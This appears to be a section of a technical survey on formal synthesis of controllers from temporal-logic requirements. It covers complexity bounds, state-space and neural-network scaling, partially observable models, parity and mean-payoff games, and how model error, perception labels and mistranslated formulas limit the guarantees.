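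Dantas and colleagues also stress that blocking unsafe actions differs from completing tasks. In one study on τ-bench, enforcement blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. These results are much worse than Agent-C's on the same benchmark, but the study used different models and a different enforcement method. Dantas and colleagues give both this finding and the claim of full conformance in closed domains their lowest certainty rating, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

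They list verified re-planning as an open problem. Agent-C can have the model replace one forbidden call with a permitted one, but they found no system that responds to a violation by generating a new series of steps that satisfies the constraints.

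## Why synthesis is hard to scale

Synthesis has to work out how tools and people might respond to a call. ContrAgent adds only a tenth of a second to a customer service task because it skips this step. The computation synthesis needs grows with the length of the formula, the number of state variables and the depth of any network in the model. If the agent cannot observe its own state, there may be no algorithm for synthesis.

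The four approaches differ in which of these difficulties they face. Finite abstraction has to represent every cell of the state space and every transition between cells. Certificate verifiers also need a fine grid, but they store no transitions. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of sampled experience and gives no proof that the policy satisfies the requirement. A shield has to model only the part of the world that its safety rule depends on. If the rule depends on two position coordinates, each divided into 20 parts, the shield's model has 400 cells, however many joints the robot has.

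### The formula

In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that LTL synthesis against an adversarial environment takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so the running time for a formula of length n can grow like 2^(2ⁿ). Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis had announced the same bound for MDPs in 1988, but for any fixed formula the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP.

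A memory task shows where the two exponentials come from. A robot passes a series of doors, each displaying an n-bit code. It then sees one more code and has to report whether that code appeared earlier. An LTL formula can express this requirement by comparing the codes bit by bit, and its length grows only modestly with n.

A nondeterministic automaton can recognise that a code has recurred by guessing at some door that this code will come up again, and remembering only that one. There are 2ⁿ possible n-bit codes, so the automaton needs roughly 2ⁿ states, which is the first exponential. The robot cannot guess, so it has to remember the set of all codes it has seen, and the 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets are the second exponential. This second exponential appears when software makes the automaton deterministic by tracking all possible guesses at once. Three-bit codes give 256 sets, four-bit codes give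 65,536, and five-bit codes give about 4.3 billion.

No translation can avoid this, because the robot has to tell all those sets apart. But storing a set takes only one bit per possible code, so 32 bits of memory are enough for five-bit codes. Methods that list every automaton state in a table fare worst. Symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states by compact formulas, do much better, but they don't remove the worst case.

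The bound also still holds after the reported refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that certain logical puzzles take time exponential in their number of variables. These puzzles belong to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Port's *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 and that Anthropic published similar work a few hours later. Many lower bounds for other problems assumed the hypothesis and are no longer supported.

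Pnueli and Rosner showed that every problem solvable in doubly exponential time can be translated efficiently into LTL synthesis. Some of those problems cannot be solved in singly exponential time, which follows from the time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965. LTL synthesis therefore cannot be solved in singly exponential time either, even if P equals NP.

LTLf and co-safe LTL have the same doubly exponential worst case, because the door task ends after finitely many steps. They are popular because they simplify synthesis in other ways. Making an automaton deterministic takes a much simpler construction on finite traces than on infinite ones, and software can then reduce the result to the smallest equivalent automaton. The remaining problem is a game in which the agent must reach an accepting state, and this is about the easiest kind of game to solve.

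GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", does lower the worst case. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced synthesis for this fragment in 2006. Its requirements combine rules for the initial state and for single steps with a condition of the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) ⇒ (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₖ).

If the environment makes each assumption true infinitely often, the agent must make each goal true infinitely often. For example, if the office door keeps opening, the robot must keep visiting both the office and the kitchen. Synthesis takes time at most cubic in the number of states of the game. That number can be exponential in the number of propositions, so synthesis can still take exponential time, but no longer doubly exponential time.

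The restriction to this fragment excludes some natural requirements, such as that a robot must eventually stay on safe ground forever and also keep returning to its charger (FG safe ∧ GF charger).

The formulas in experiments with neural networks are short and add only modest computation. Badings and colleagues synthesised policies for the same three-dimensional vehicle twice, once for a reach-avoid requirement and once for the wet-patch task. With 10,000 samples per pair, the abstraction took about five minutes in both cases. Dynamic programming took 36 seconds for the reach-avoid requirement and 155 seconds for the wet-patch task, partly because DARSY has a faster dedicated solver for reach-avoid. Doubling the grid's resolution would have added more computation than the richer formula did.

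### The state space

If a designer divides each state variable into 20 parts, two variables give 400 cells, five give 3.2 million and ten give about 10¹³. With one byte per cell for the chosen action, the policy table for ten variables would take up about 10 terabytes, not counting the transition probabilities.

The number of transitions grows even faster than the number of cells. DARSY's benchmarks include a series of temperature-control systems that have 12 cells per dimension and differ mainly in their number of dimensions. The abstraction has 2.1 × 10⁴ transitions in two dimensions, 3.0 × 10⁶ in three and 4.3 × 10⁸ in four, so each added dimension multiplies the total by more than 140.

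That factor is 12 × 2 × 6 = 144. There are 12 times as many cells and twice as many actions, and the noise can take the system to about six times as many cells as before, since each state-action pair has roughly 6ⁿ possible successors in n dimensions. At this rate, a five-dimensional version would have about 6 × 10¹⁰ transitions. Storing the two ends of each interval as four-byte numbers would take about 500 GB.

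With 10,000 samples per pair, the certified bound falls only slightly, from 0.973 in two dimensions to 0.966 in three and 0.958 in four. Time and memory therefore limit the method before the bound becomes too weak to be useful. With 100,000 samples, building the plain abstraction took 2.4 seconds in two dimensions, 44 seconds in three and 23 minutes in four. The two-layer version took 83 minutes in four dimensions, probably because it needed more than the laptop's 24 GB of memory and had to use the much slower disk.

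Splitting only the cells that matter has a limited benefit. Adams and colleagues' refined abstraction of a car had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid. At 20 cells per dimension, each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by 20, so a fivefold reduction offsets about half a dimension.

### The network

A neural model of the dynamics adds to this computation because bounds on a deep network get looser with every layer, and the usual way to tighten them is to use smaller cells.

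Suppose the true system halves its state at each step, and a network represents this as x′ = x − 0.5 · N(x). Each layer of N computes max(0, t) − max(0, −t), which equals t, so N returns its input unchanged. From the cell [−1, 1], the next state always lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

Linear relaxation does not show that this system always moves inwards. On this cell it bounds max(0, t) between 0 and the line (t + 1)/2, and treats max(0, −t) similarly. With one layer, the resulting enclosure for the next state is [−1, 1], twice as wide as the true range. With two layers it is [−1.25, 1.25], with three [−1.375, 1.375], and with more it approaches [−1.5, 1.5]. The bounds for each layer are valid, but each layer adds to the slack left by the one before. The enclosure therefore fails to rule out outward movement, and a planner may find no action that it can prove safe.

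In this example, cutting the cell at 0 makes the relaxation exact, because every unit is always active or always inactive on each half. In a trained network the units switch at many different places, and a deeper network usually needs smaller cells before most units stop switching inside them. Halving the cells in every dimension multiplies their number by 32 in five dimensions and by 1,024 in ten, so added depth increases the computation more when there are more dimensions.

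A verifier can also split on the units, treating each uncertain unit as active in one case and inactive in another. This avoids a finer grid, but k uncertain units can produce 2ᵏ cases, or about a billion for k = 30. The verifier must also run its checks for every cell and action. In Adams and colleagues' five-dimensional example, building the interval MDPs took most of the time, even though the networks are tiny by current standards.

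### What the agent cannot see

Synthesis can also be hard for finite models if the agent cannot fully observe its state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every partially observable MDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability in an unlimited number of steps.

Synthesis is hard to scale because a belief can hold unlimited information. For example, suppose a system has two states, A and B, and the agent observes nothing. The probability p that the system is in B starts at 0. Action 0 has no effect in A and moves the system from B to A with probability 1/2, so p becomes p/2. Action 1 has no effect in B and moves the system from A to B with probability 1/2, so p becomes p/2 + 1/2.

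If the agent takes the actions 1, 1, 0, then p goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, which lists the actions with the latest first. So p records every action the agent has taken, however many there are. With a few more states, such numbers can represent the memory of a general computer. Deciding whether some sequence of actions pushes the success probability above a threshold is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever produces a certain result.

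A designer can recover decidability by restricting the problem. If the number of steps is fixed, there are only finitely many plans. If rewards are discounted, those far in the future hardly matter, so NS-HSVI can return bounds as close together as the designer likes. If the policy's memory is fixed, as in Carr and colleagues' extracted policies, a model checker can compute each candidate's exact success probability, though a better policy might need more memory.

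Dropping the probabilities also works. A belief is then a set of possible states, and a model with s states has at most 2ˢ such sets. This limit is finite, but it is about a million for 20 states and more than 10¹²⁰ for a grid of 400 cells.

### The games behind synthesis

When the environment acts as an opponent, combining the model with a deterministic automaton for the formula gives a game on a graph, usually a parity game for full LTL. In *Reproducing parity game algorithms with Oink*, Van Dijk calls parity games central to practical LTL synthesis.

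Two players, Even and Odd, move a token along the edges of a graph in which every node has a whole number called its priority. Each node belongs to one of the players, who chooses the token's next edge from that node. Play never ends, and Even wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For the requirement GF kitchen, the designer can give kitchen nodes priority 0 and all others priority 1, and have the agent play as Even.

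Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla asked in 1991 whether a computer can find the winner of a parity game in polynomial time. The best answer so far is a quasi-polynomial algorithm that Cristian Calude and four colleagues found in 2017. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes this as near polynomial time and says Marcin Jurdziński and Ranko Lazić then reduced the memory needed to nearly linear. For N = 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial function, N^(log₂ N), is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for the cubic function N³ and about 10³⁰¹ for the exponential function 2ᴺ.

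*Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, November 2025) presents an algorithm that would settle the question, with a running time of O(n² · (n + m)) for n nodes and m edges. The algorithm repeatedly picks out a set of nodes that one player is supposed to win. In a set for Even, a node with an odd priority may stay if Even can force the token from there to a node with a lower, even priority. But the algorithm computes these exemptions only once, for the whole game, and keeps them even after it removes the lower-priority nodes they depend on.

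A game with five nodes is enough to make this fail.

| Node | Priority | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| A (Even chooses) | 1 | to B or C |
| B | 2 | to A |
| C | 0 | to D |
| D | 3 | to E |
| E | 3 | to D |

If Even always moves from A to B, the lowest recurring priority is 1. If Even ever moves to C, the token ends up circling between D and E, where the only priority is 3. Odd therefore wins from every node. The algorithm exempts A because Even can move from A to C, which has priority 0. It then removes C, since C leads only to D and E, but it keeps A's exemption and awards A and B to Even. The theorem that every selected set is winning is therefore false, and the algorithm as published does not solve parity games.

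It is not known whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time. A faster solver would help with games that software can build but not solve, but it would not shrink the games, which in LTL synthesis can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

There has been more progress on mean-payoff games, in which every edge has a cost and one player tries to minimise the long-run average cost while the other tries to maximise it. These games suit requirements such as keeping a robot's average energy use below a limit. They are at least as hard as parity games, because a designer can turn priorities into costs by making each lower priority outweigh all the higher ones. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) report that the best earlier algorithms were either fast only when the costs were small numbers, or randomised and took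 subexponential time. In a note added before publication, they report that OpenAI has announced a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The preprint dates from September 2026.

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a similar result with a different method. OpenAI's algorithms use the structure of the games, whereas theirs applies to any suitable update rule, including discounted value updates. Ordinary value iteration gets slow as the discount factor approaches 1. Their algorithm keeps a box that contains the correct values. In each round it moves one of the two faces inwards in every coordinate, which shrinks each side by an eighth. About 104 rounds reduce the box to a millionth of its original width, whatever the discount factor. Deciding which faces are safe to move takes the most computation, with a running time quasi-polynomial in the number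 of states.

This result covers games with both chance and an opponent, such as turn-based stochastic parity games. These games matter for interval MDPs, where an adversary picks the probabilities, when the requirements are on infinite traces.

A designer needs a strategy as well as the value of each state. In a discounted game, the strategy is easy to find once the values are known, because each player can pick any action that achieves the value. Dorfman and Zwick prove that this method fails for mean-payoff games, where finding optimal strategies is essentially as hard as solving the game from scratch, even when all the values are known. The shielded robot had a simple version of this problem, since it could always still reach the corridor but never went there.

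Practical solvers mostly use other algorithms, such as strategy iteration, which fixes one player's strategy, computes the best response, improves the strategy and repeats. It can take exponential time on specially constructed games but is usually fast. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) helps explain why. It proves that a version of strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the numbers in any game, because the slow cases depend on precise combinations of those numbers.

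When the game involves chance, strategy iteration is slow because each best response requires solving an MDP. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) gives the first value iteration for these games with both lower and upper bounds. If two states lead only to each other, the ordinary update only requires their values to be equal, so any number from 0 to 1 satisfies it. The correct value is 0 or 1, depending on the priorities in the loop, which the update ignores. The algorithm therefore computes, as it runs, the regions each player can win with certainty, and uses them to correct the values.

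### What the remedies buy

Structural abstraction reduces the number of transition intervals that must be stored. Where the noise is independent in each coordinate, Mathiesen and colleagues store bounds for each axis instead of for each target cell. If the noise in the temperature series were independent in this way, a pair with 6ⁿ possible successors would need only 6n intervals. The next table applies this saving to the series under that assumption. For five and six dimensions, the figures without the saving are extrapolated from the measured pattern.

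| Dimensions | Cells | Plain transitions | Intervals stored by axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 2.1 × 10⁴ | 6.9 × 10³ |
| 3 | 1,728 | 3.0 × 10⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁵ |
| 4 | 20,736 | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁶ |
| 5 | 248,832 | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 6 | 2,985,984 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 6.9 × 10⁹ |

A five-dimensional system stored by axis takes less space than a four-dimensional one stored in the plain way. The saving rises from 54-fold in four dimensions to about 1,300-fold in six, where the designer needs it more. This fits with Mathiesen and colleagues' success on systems with six and seven dimensions. But the figures in the last column still grow nearly 30-fold with each added dimension, because storing by axis doesn't reduce the number of cells.

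Compositional abstraction reduces the number of cells by abstracting parts of a system separately. Suppose a ten-dimensional system consists of two five-dimensional parts that influence each other only weakly. With 20 divisions per dimension, abstracting the parts separately takes 6.4 million cells instead of about 10¹³. The planner for each part treats the other part's influence as a disturbance that an adversary controls within a known bound.

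Planning for each part of the system separately reduces computation far more than any other available method, but whether it works depends entirely on the system. If the parts interact strongly, each planner has to allow for such large disturbances from the others that it can prove little. The requirement must also divide into separate requirements for each part, as "each robot stays in its lane" does and "the robots meet in one room" does not. Combining the parts' guarantees also weakens them. If ten parts each satisfy their requirement with probability at least 0.99, then without assuming independence, the designer can conclude only that all ten do so with probability at least 0.90.

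Parallel tools such as AMYTISS and IMPaCT speed up the computation by spreading it over many processors, but they do not make the problem smaller. In the temperature series, each added dimension multiplies the number of transitions by 144, so a perfect thousandfold speed-up would allow only about 1.4 more dimensions in the same time. Extra processors ease memory limits only if they come with their own memory. Badings and colleagues also plan to test DARSY on graphics processors to speed it up. This should help more with refining grids than with adding dimensions.

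It is hard to say which tool scales best, although the 2025 ARCH competition report on stochastic models compares several of them on shared benchmarks. Badings and colleagues list FAUST², StocHy, AMYTISS, SySCoRe and IMPaCT as the established abstraction tools, and point out that all five need an exact model of the dynamics. DARSY does not need one, so a difference in running time between it and the others would partly reflect what the designer had to know. NNSynth's speed-up over AMYTISS is also hard to interpret, because NNSynth did not produce a useful certified bound.

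### The largest systems under each view

The next table compares the largest examples. Dimension is a crude measure of difficulty, since a smooth six-dimensional system with little noise can be easier than a delicate three-dimensional one. Even so, the proofs for continuous systems stop at about seven dimensions, while learning can handle a whole simulated animal but provides no proofs about it. The enforcement results avoid this trade-off only by proving something narrower. Agent-C works with very large language models because its check does not depend on their internals, and for the same reason it cannot guarantee that they will finish the task.

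| View | System | Size | What was proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite abstraction | Mathiesen and colleagues: systems with known dynamics | 7 dimensions | Success probability above 0.95 for the model |
| | Adams and colleagues: neural dynamics with Gaussian noise | 5 dimensions, about 15,000 cells | Lower and upper bounds on success for the neural model |
| | Majumdar and colleagues: car with a compressed neural policy | 5 dimensions | Reach-avoid from every winning cell, if the sampled abstraction is correct |
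| | Badings and colleagues: temperature control from samples | 4 dimensions, 430 million transitions | Safety probability of at least 0.995, with 99.9% confidence and a valid Lipschitz constant |
| | Carr and colleagues: robot with a limited view on a known grid | About 4 million discrete states | Success probability of 0.95 for the extracted policy, not for the network |
| | Yan and colleagues: two aircraft with neural perception | 36,639 states from one starting state | An equilibrium over 4 seconds, for the assumed rewards |
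| Certificate function | Žikelić and colleagues: neural policies with known dynamics | 2 dimensions, two hidden layers of 128 units | Reach-avoid probability of at least 0.90 |
| Learning from the formula | Guo and colleagues: four-legged robot controlled by joint torques | Whole simulated body | Nothing; success rates are measured |
| Enforcement at run time | Riccardi and colleagues: car with an online optimiser | 3 dimensions | Reach-avoid probability of at least 0.992 for any permitted inputs |
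| | Kamath and colleagues: language-model agents calling tools | 165 customer service tasks | Every permitted call leaves a way to comply with the rules, but completion is not guaranteed |

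## What a synthesis guarantee does and does not cover

Suppose a designer synthesises a policy for a delivery robot, and the software reports a probability of at least 0.95 that the robot will reach its goal within 50 steps without entering unsafe ground. This figure depends on three inputs: a model of how the robot moves, a labelling function that gives the states where "goal" and "unsafe" hold, and a temporal logic formula for the requirement. A mistake in any of them can make the figure meaningless, even if the proof is correct.

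Abstractions, certificates and shields need a model, the right formula and correct labels. Reinforcement learning can do without a model, but it still needs the right formula and correct labels, because the agent's reward depends on the labels.

### From the model to the machine

Tumova and colleagues point out that in many real settings, models are approximate or unavailable. The bounds that Adams and colleagues compute account for noise and cell size, but not for the difference between the network's prediction and the vehicle's motion. If the network predicts that the vehicle stops within half a metre on a floor where it needs a full metre, this error does not affect the proof.

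If the designer can bound this difference, the abstraction can include it. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the network mapped a cell to predictions between 1.0 and 1.6, and the probability of landing in the target cell was between 0.477 and 0.645. If the vehicle always ends up within 0.1 of the prediction, apart from noise, the range becomes 0.9 to 1.7 and the probability interval widens to between 0.442 and 0.661. Robust dynamic programming then accounts for the worst prediction error as well as the worst state in the cell, so its lower bound holds for the vehicle.

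The designer can also correct the figure afterwards. Suppose that, from any state, the model and the robot assign probabilities to the next state that differ by at most ε for any set of states. One can then imagine running the two side by side so that they move to the same state with probability at least 1 − ε at every step. They stay together for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. If the model guarantees a probability p, the robot therefore succeeds with probability at least

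p − (1 − (1 − ε)^H).

With p = 0.95, this gives the following guarantees.

| Error per step, ε | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.945 | 0.901 |
| 0.001 | 0.901 | 0.556 |
| 0.01 | 0.555 | none |

An ε of 0.001 requires very accurate predictions. If Gaussian noise moves the robot by about 1 centimetre per step in one dimension, the network has to predict the next position to within about 0.025 millimetres. An error of 1 millimetre gives an ε of about 0.04 and lowers the guarantee over 50 steps to 0.08.

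The correction is severe because it counts every disagreement between model and robot as a failure. Including the error in the abstraction is usually better, because the adversary can then weaken the guarantee only where a small deviation leads to a worse cell. For a robot in the middle of a wide corridor, an error of 1 millimetre barely weakens the guarantee.

It is hard to find a bound that holds. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, called formally measuring this learning error an open problem for neural dynamic models. Statistical estimates existed, but nobody could propagate them through the synthesis. They put a Gaussian process on top of the network. The network turns the state into a set of features, and the Gaussian process uses these to predict the next state, with a variance that is larger where there are few data. The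 abstraction uses the sum of this variance and the noise variance. Reed and colleagues bound the mean and variance over each cell, compute probability intervals from these bounds, and apply the method to systems with up to five dimensions.

This approach instead assumes that the real dynamics are a typical sample from the Gaussian process. Reed and colleagues warn that a badly trained network can make the process underestimate its uncertainty. Like Wicker and colleagues' method, the calculation treats the learning error as noise drawn anew at every step, so it can underestimate a steady drift. Nazeri and colleagues' sampled abstractions need no learned model, but they depend on a Lipschitz constant and a stated confidence level.

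### When a network supplies the labels

A robot that relies on a classifier to recognise danger can follow its policy perfectly and still fail because the classifier makes a mistake. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present a method called DeepDECS that includes the classifier's measured errors in the model used to synthesise the policy. In their example, a robot stops at a waypoint while another agent moves nearby. A neural network uses the other agent's position, speed and direction to predict whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot then proceeds or waits. The robot must finish its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9.

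1. It runs the trained network on a labelled test set and counts how often the network reports each class for each true class.
2. It counts separately the inputs that pass a quick check, for example that the network's confidence is at least 0.8. The robot can repeat this check during operation.
3. It puts the resulting probabilities into a Markov model. The true situation determines whether a collision happens, but the controller can use only the network's report and the result of the check.
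4. It searches for controllers that meet the requirement and offer the best trade-offs between safety and travel time.

The test set had 49,000 inputs.

| True situation | Reported "collision", check passed | Reported "clear", check passed | Reported "collision", check failed | Reported "clear", check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

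In the model, another agent is nearby with probability 0.8 and, if nearby, is on a collision course with probability 0.25. After waiting, the robot looks again. A robot that always proceeds passes the waypoint safely with probability 0.80. Given the table's error rates, a robot that proceeds on every report of "clear" passes safely with probability 0.972. If it also requires the check to pass, the probability rises to 0.988, but it waits about 0.8 times on average instead of 0.5. A planner that assumed the network was always correct would compute a probability of 1 for either rule. Over a journey with four such waypoints, the probabilities fall to 0.894 and 0.955, so only the more cautious rule meets the requirement.

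Calinescu and colleagues assume that the test set represents what the robot will meet in operation. Their model also assumes that the network's errors are independent each time the robot looks. If the errors are independent, a controller that waits for three reports of "clear" in a row misses a collision course with probability 0.095³, or about 0.0009. If the network makes the same mistake every time it sees the same situation, the probability stays at 0.095.

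Two related methods update the error model. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to synthesise a new controller when engineers update the network and its measured uncertainty changes. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) searches for runs in which perception errors cause a safety violation, uses those runs to improve a simple model of the errors, and synthesises a controller that tolerates the errors. In simulation, the method produced safe controllers for lane keeping and automatic braking.

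### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a network's single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α. The designer runs the network on n labelled images that it did not see in training, and scores each image as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label. Let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order. For a new image, the set contains every label for which 1 minus the network's assigned probability is at most q. The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the n labelled images.

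Suppose that n is 999, α is 0.01 and the 990th score is 0.85. The network assigns probability 0.7 to "dry", 0.2 to "wet" and 0.1 to "carpet", which gives them scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The set contains "dry" and "wet" because their scores are below 0.85. A planner can let an adversary pick the true label from this set. In the wet-patch task, the robot would then take the carpet route, because going straight fails if the patch is wet.

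Errors accumulate here too. Over 50 images with α = 0.01, the probability that at least one set misses the true label can be as high as 0.5. Keeping it to at most 0.05 requires an α of 0.001 and at least 999 labelled images. It also makes the sets larger, so the planner becomes more cautious. For the delivery robot with a model error of 0.001 per step, this remaining error would lower the guarantee from 0.90 to about 0.85.

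The probability 1 − α is also an average over all images. If 1 per cent of the images show the building at night, the sets could be wrong for all of them and still be right 99 per cent of the time. A new policy can also take the robot to places that the labelled images do not represent.

### Learning the labels from rewards

Some tasks have no labelled images. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (February 2026) learns the labelling function together with the policy. The agent receives images, a co-safe formula, and a reward of 1 when it satisfies the formula or −1 when it can no longer do so. A network estimates the probability of each label for every image in a recorded run. The method passes these probabilities through the formula's automaton to predict the reward, then adjusts the network to bring the prediction closer to the actual reward.

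Different labellings can explain the same rewards. If every task required visiting an egg and a pickaxe in either order, a network that swapped their labels would still predict all the rewards correctly. Training on 10,000 formulas makes such errors easier to detect, because some formulas treat the two objects differently.

In a grid world, agents with learned labels did about as well as agents with the true ones. On a continuous plane with coloured zones, the learned labels were more than 95 per cent accurate. For tasks made up of several sequences of visits, the average return was 0.999 with either set of labels. On unseen formulas with more sequences, it was 0.930 with learned labels and 0.983 with true ones. No agent on this plane learned the tasks that required avoiding something throughout, even with the true labels.

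An accuracy of 95 per cent is far too low for a guarantee about a whole run. If errors were independent, the agent would have only a 0.08 probability of labelling 50 images in a row correctly, and one false "goal" permanently changes the formula it tracks. The returns were good anyway, perhaps because most errors occurred at the edges of zones, where they did little harm. The method also needs correct rewards during training, so something outside the agent must still determine whether the agent has satisfied the formula.

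### When the formula is wrong

Many users cannot write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate their instructions. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such translations, counting one as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | Robot commands | Formula shapes absent from the training data | Mine rover commands |
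|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for the task | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

The third translator is small enough to run on a robot. It answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must never enter a certain place, and a fixed program builds the formula from the answers. Every formula built this way is well formed, but Schön and colleagues stress that it can still have the wrong meaning.

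Language models translate English into temporal logic less accurately as the formulas get more complex. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas and had language models paraphrase them in English. With examples in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69 per cent correctly. It correctly translated 48 per cent of instructions for a simulated vehicle moving among coloured regions.

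Some of the mistakes were in the English paraphrases rather than in the translation. Reviewers rewrote 29 per cent of the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The synthesis tool found a controller for 97 per cent of the correct translations it supported, and every controller satisfied its formula.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) found a recurring error that reverses an implication. If a hospital robot may be in the ward only when it is disinfected, the correct formula is G(ward ⇒ disinfected). The reversed formula, G(disinfected ⇒ ward), permits a robot that is never disinfected to go anywhere, including the ward. A synthesis tool could return a policy that lets the robot do this, with a valid proof that the policy satisfies the reversed formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found that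 older general-purpose models such as GPT-4o often used propositions that did not exist in the given context.

If a translator produces the correct formula 97 per cent of the time, then in the other 3 per cent of cases the guarantee is for a different requirement. Repeating the trip does not help, because the robot's policy still comes from the wrong formula. Noise and perception errors instead lower the chance of success on each trip.

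Even experts can write a formula that permits something they did not intend. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a small maze. The first has to keep visiting two corners, but the second can block its way. The designer therefore assumes that the second robot also keeps visiting two corners of its own, and asks for a strategy that satisfies

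(GF a₁ ∧ GF a₂) ⇒ (GF g₁ ∧ GF g₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the second robot's corners and g₁ and g₂ the first robot's. The synthesis tool slugs found a strategy in which the first robot parks where the second can no longer complete its visits. This makes the assumption false and the formula true, although the first robot never completes its own task. The authors' remedy is to require that the second robot always has some way to fulfil the assumption. No LTL formula can express this condition, so they changed the synthesis algorithm, and the new version has the same asymptotic complexity as the usual one.

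Bayat and colleagues try to catch mistranslations by using fixed rules to convert the formula back into English and asking the user to confirm it. They have not yet measured how often users notice an error. They also mention a 2025 translator that combines conformal prediction with human help. Neither check would catch the problem in the maze, because that formula is a faithful translation of what the designer asked for. Hand-written rules for tool calls can also be incomplete, as shown by the unsafe runs that ContrAgent missed.

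### Proofs compared with test runs

Critics argue that a proof gives little assurance if nobody has verified its assumptions. Dantas and colleagues point out that, for language-model agents, a model checker with the wrong formula can find no violation in an unsafe plan, which gives the designer false confidence. Defenders of synthesis reply that every method makes assumptions, and that a formal one at least makes them explicit. Manganaris and colleagues note that saying a system behaves "as desired" is ambiguous, and that choosing a formal model is the first step in removing the ambiguity. Once an assumption is explicit, engineers can test it, as Calinescu and colleagues do with their classifier.

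The alternative is to test the real robot. The designer can claim with 99.9 per cent confidence that the success probability is at least 0.95 if the robot completes 135 independent trips without a failure, since 135 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.001. These trips test the model's accuracy, the labels and the policy together. They also test the formula if a person judges whether each trip went well.

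A test result applies only to the conditions of the test, and a new policy needs a new test. Requiring a perfect record is also strict, because a policy with a true success probability of 0.97 meets the requirement but would complete 135 trips without a failure less than 2 per cent of the time. A practical test has to allow some failures and include more trips. No number of finite trips can establish a requirement such as GF kitchen (visit the kitchen infinitely often), whereas a proof can establish it for a model.

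Testing the assumptions of a proof can take as much data as testing the policy. Suppose the designer tests the assumption that the network's prediction is never off by more than 0.1. If 6,750 randomly chosen steps contain no larger error, the designer can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that larger errors occur in at most about 0.1 per cent of steps. Over 50 steps, such errors could still lower a guarantee of 0.95 to 0.90. Testing the policy on the 135 trips also takes up to 6,750 steps, and it supports the stronger figure of 0.95.

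The proof therefore saves no data for a single policy and starting point. As with DARSY's samples, the advantage is that the same measurements can be reused in many proofs, as long as they cover the states and actions each new policy uses.

Falsification, which searches for a run that violates the requirement, can find failures that random trips would miss. However, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, if it finds no failures, it gives no guarantee that none exist.

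Proofs and tests differ most when the probabilities are very high. Showing by testing that the success probability is at least 0.99999, with 99.9 per cent confidence, would take about 690,000 trips without a failure. Synthesis can produce such a figure from a model in minutes, but the model and the labels would have to be just as reliable, and confirming that by sampling would also take a huge amount of data. A designer who claims such a figure needs knowledge that does not come from sampling, such as a mechanical limit on the robot's speed.
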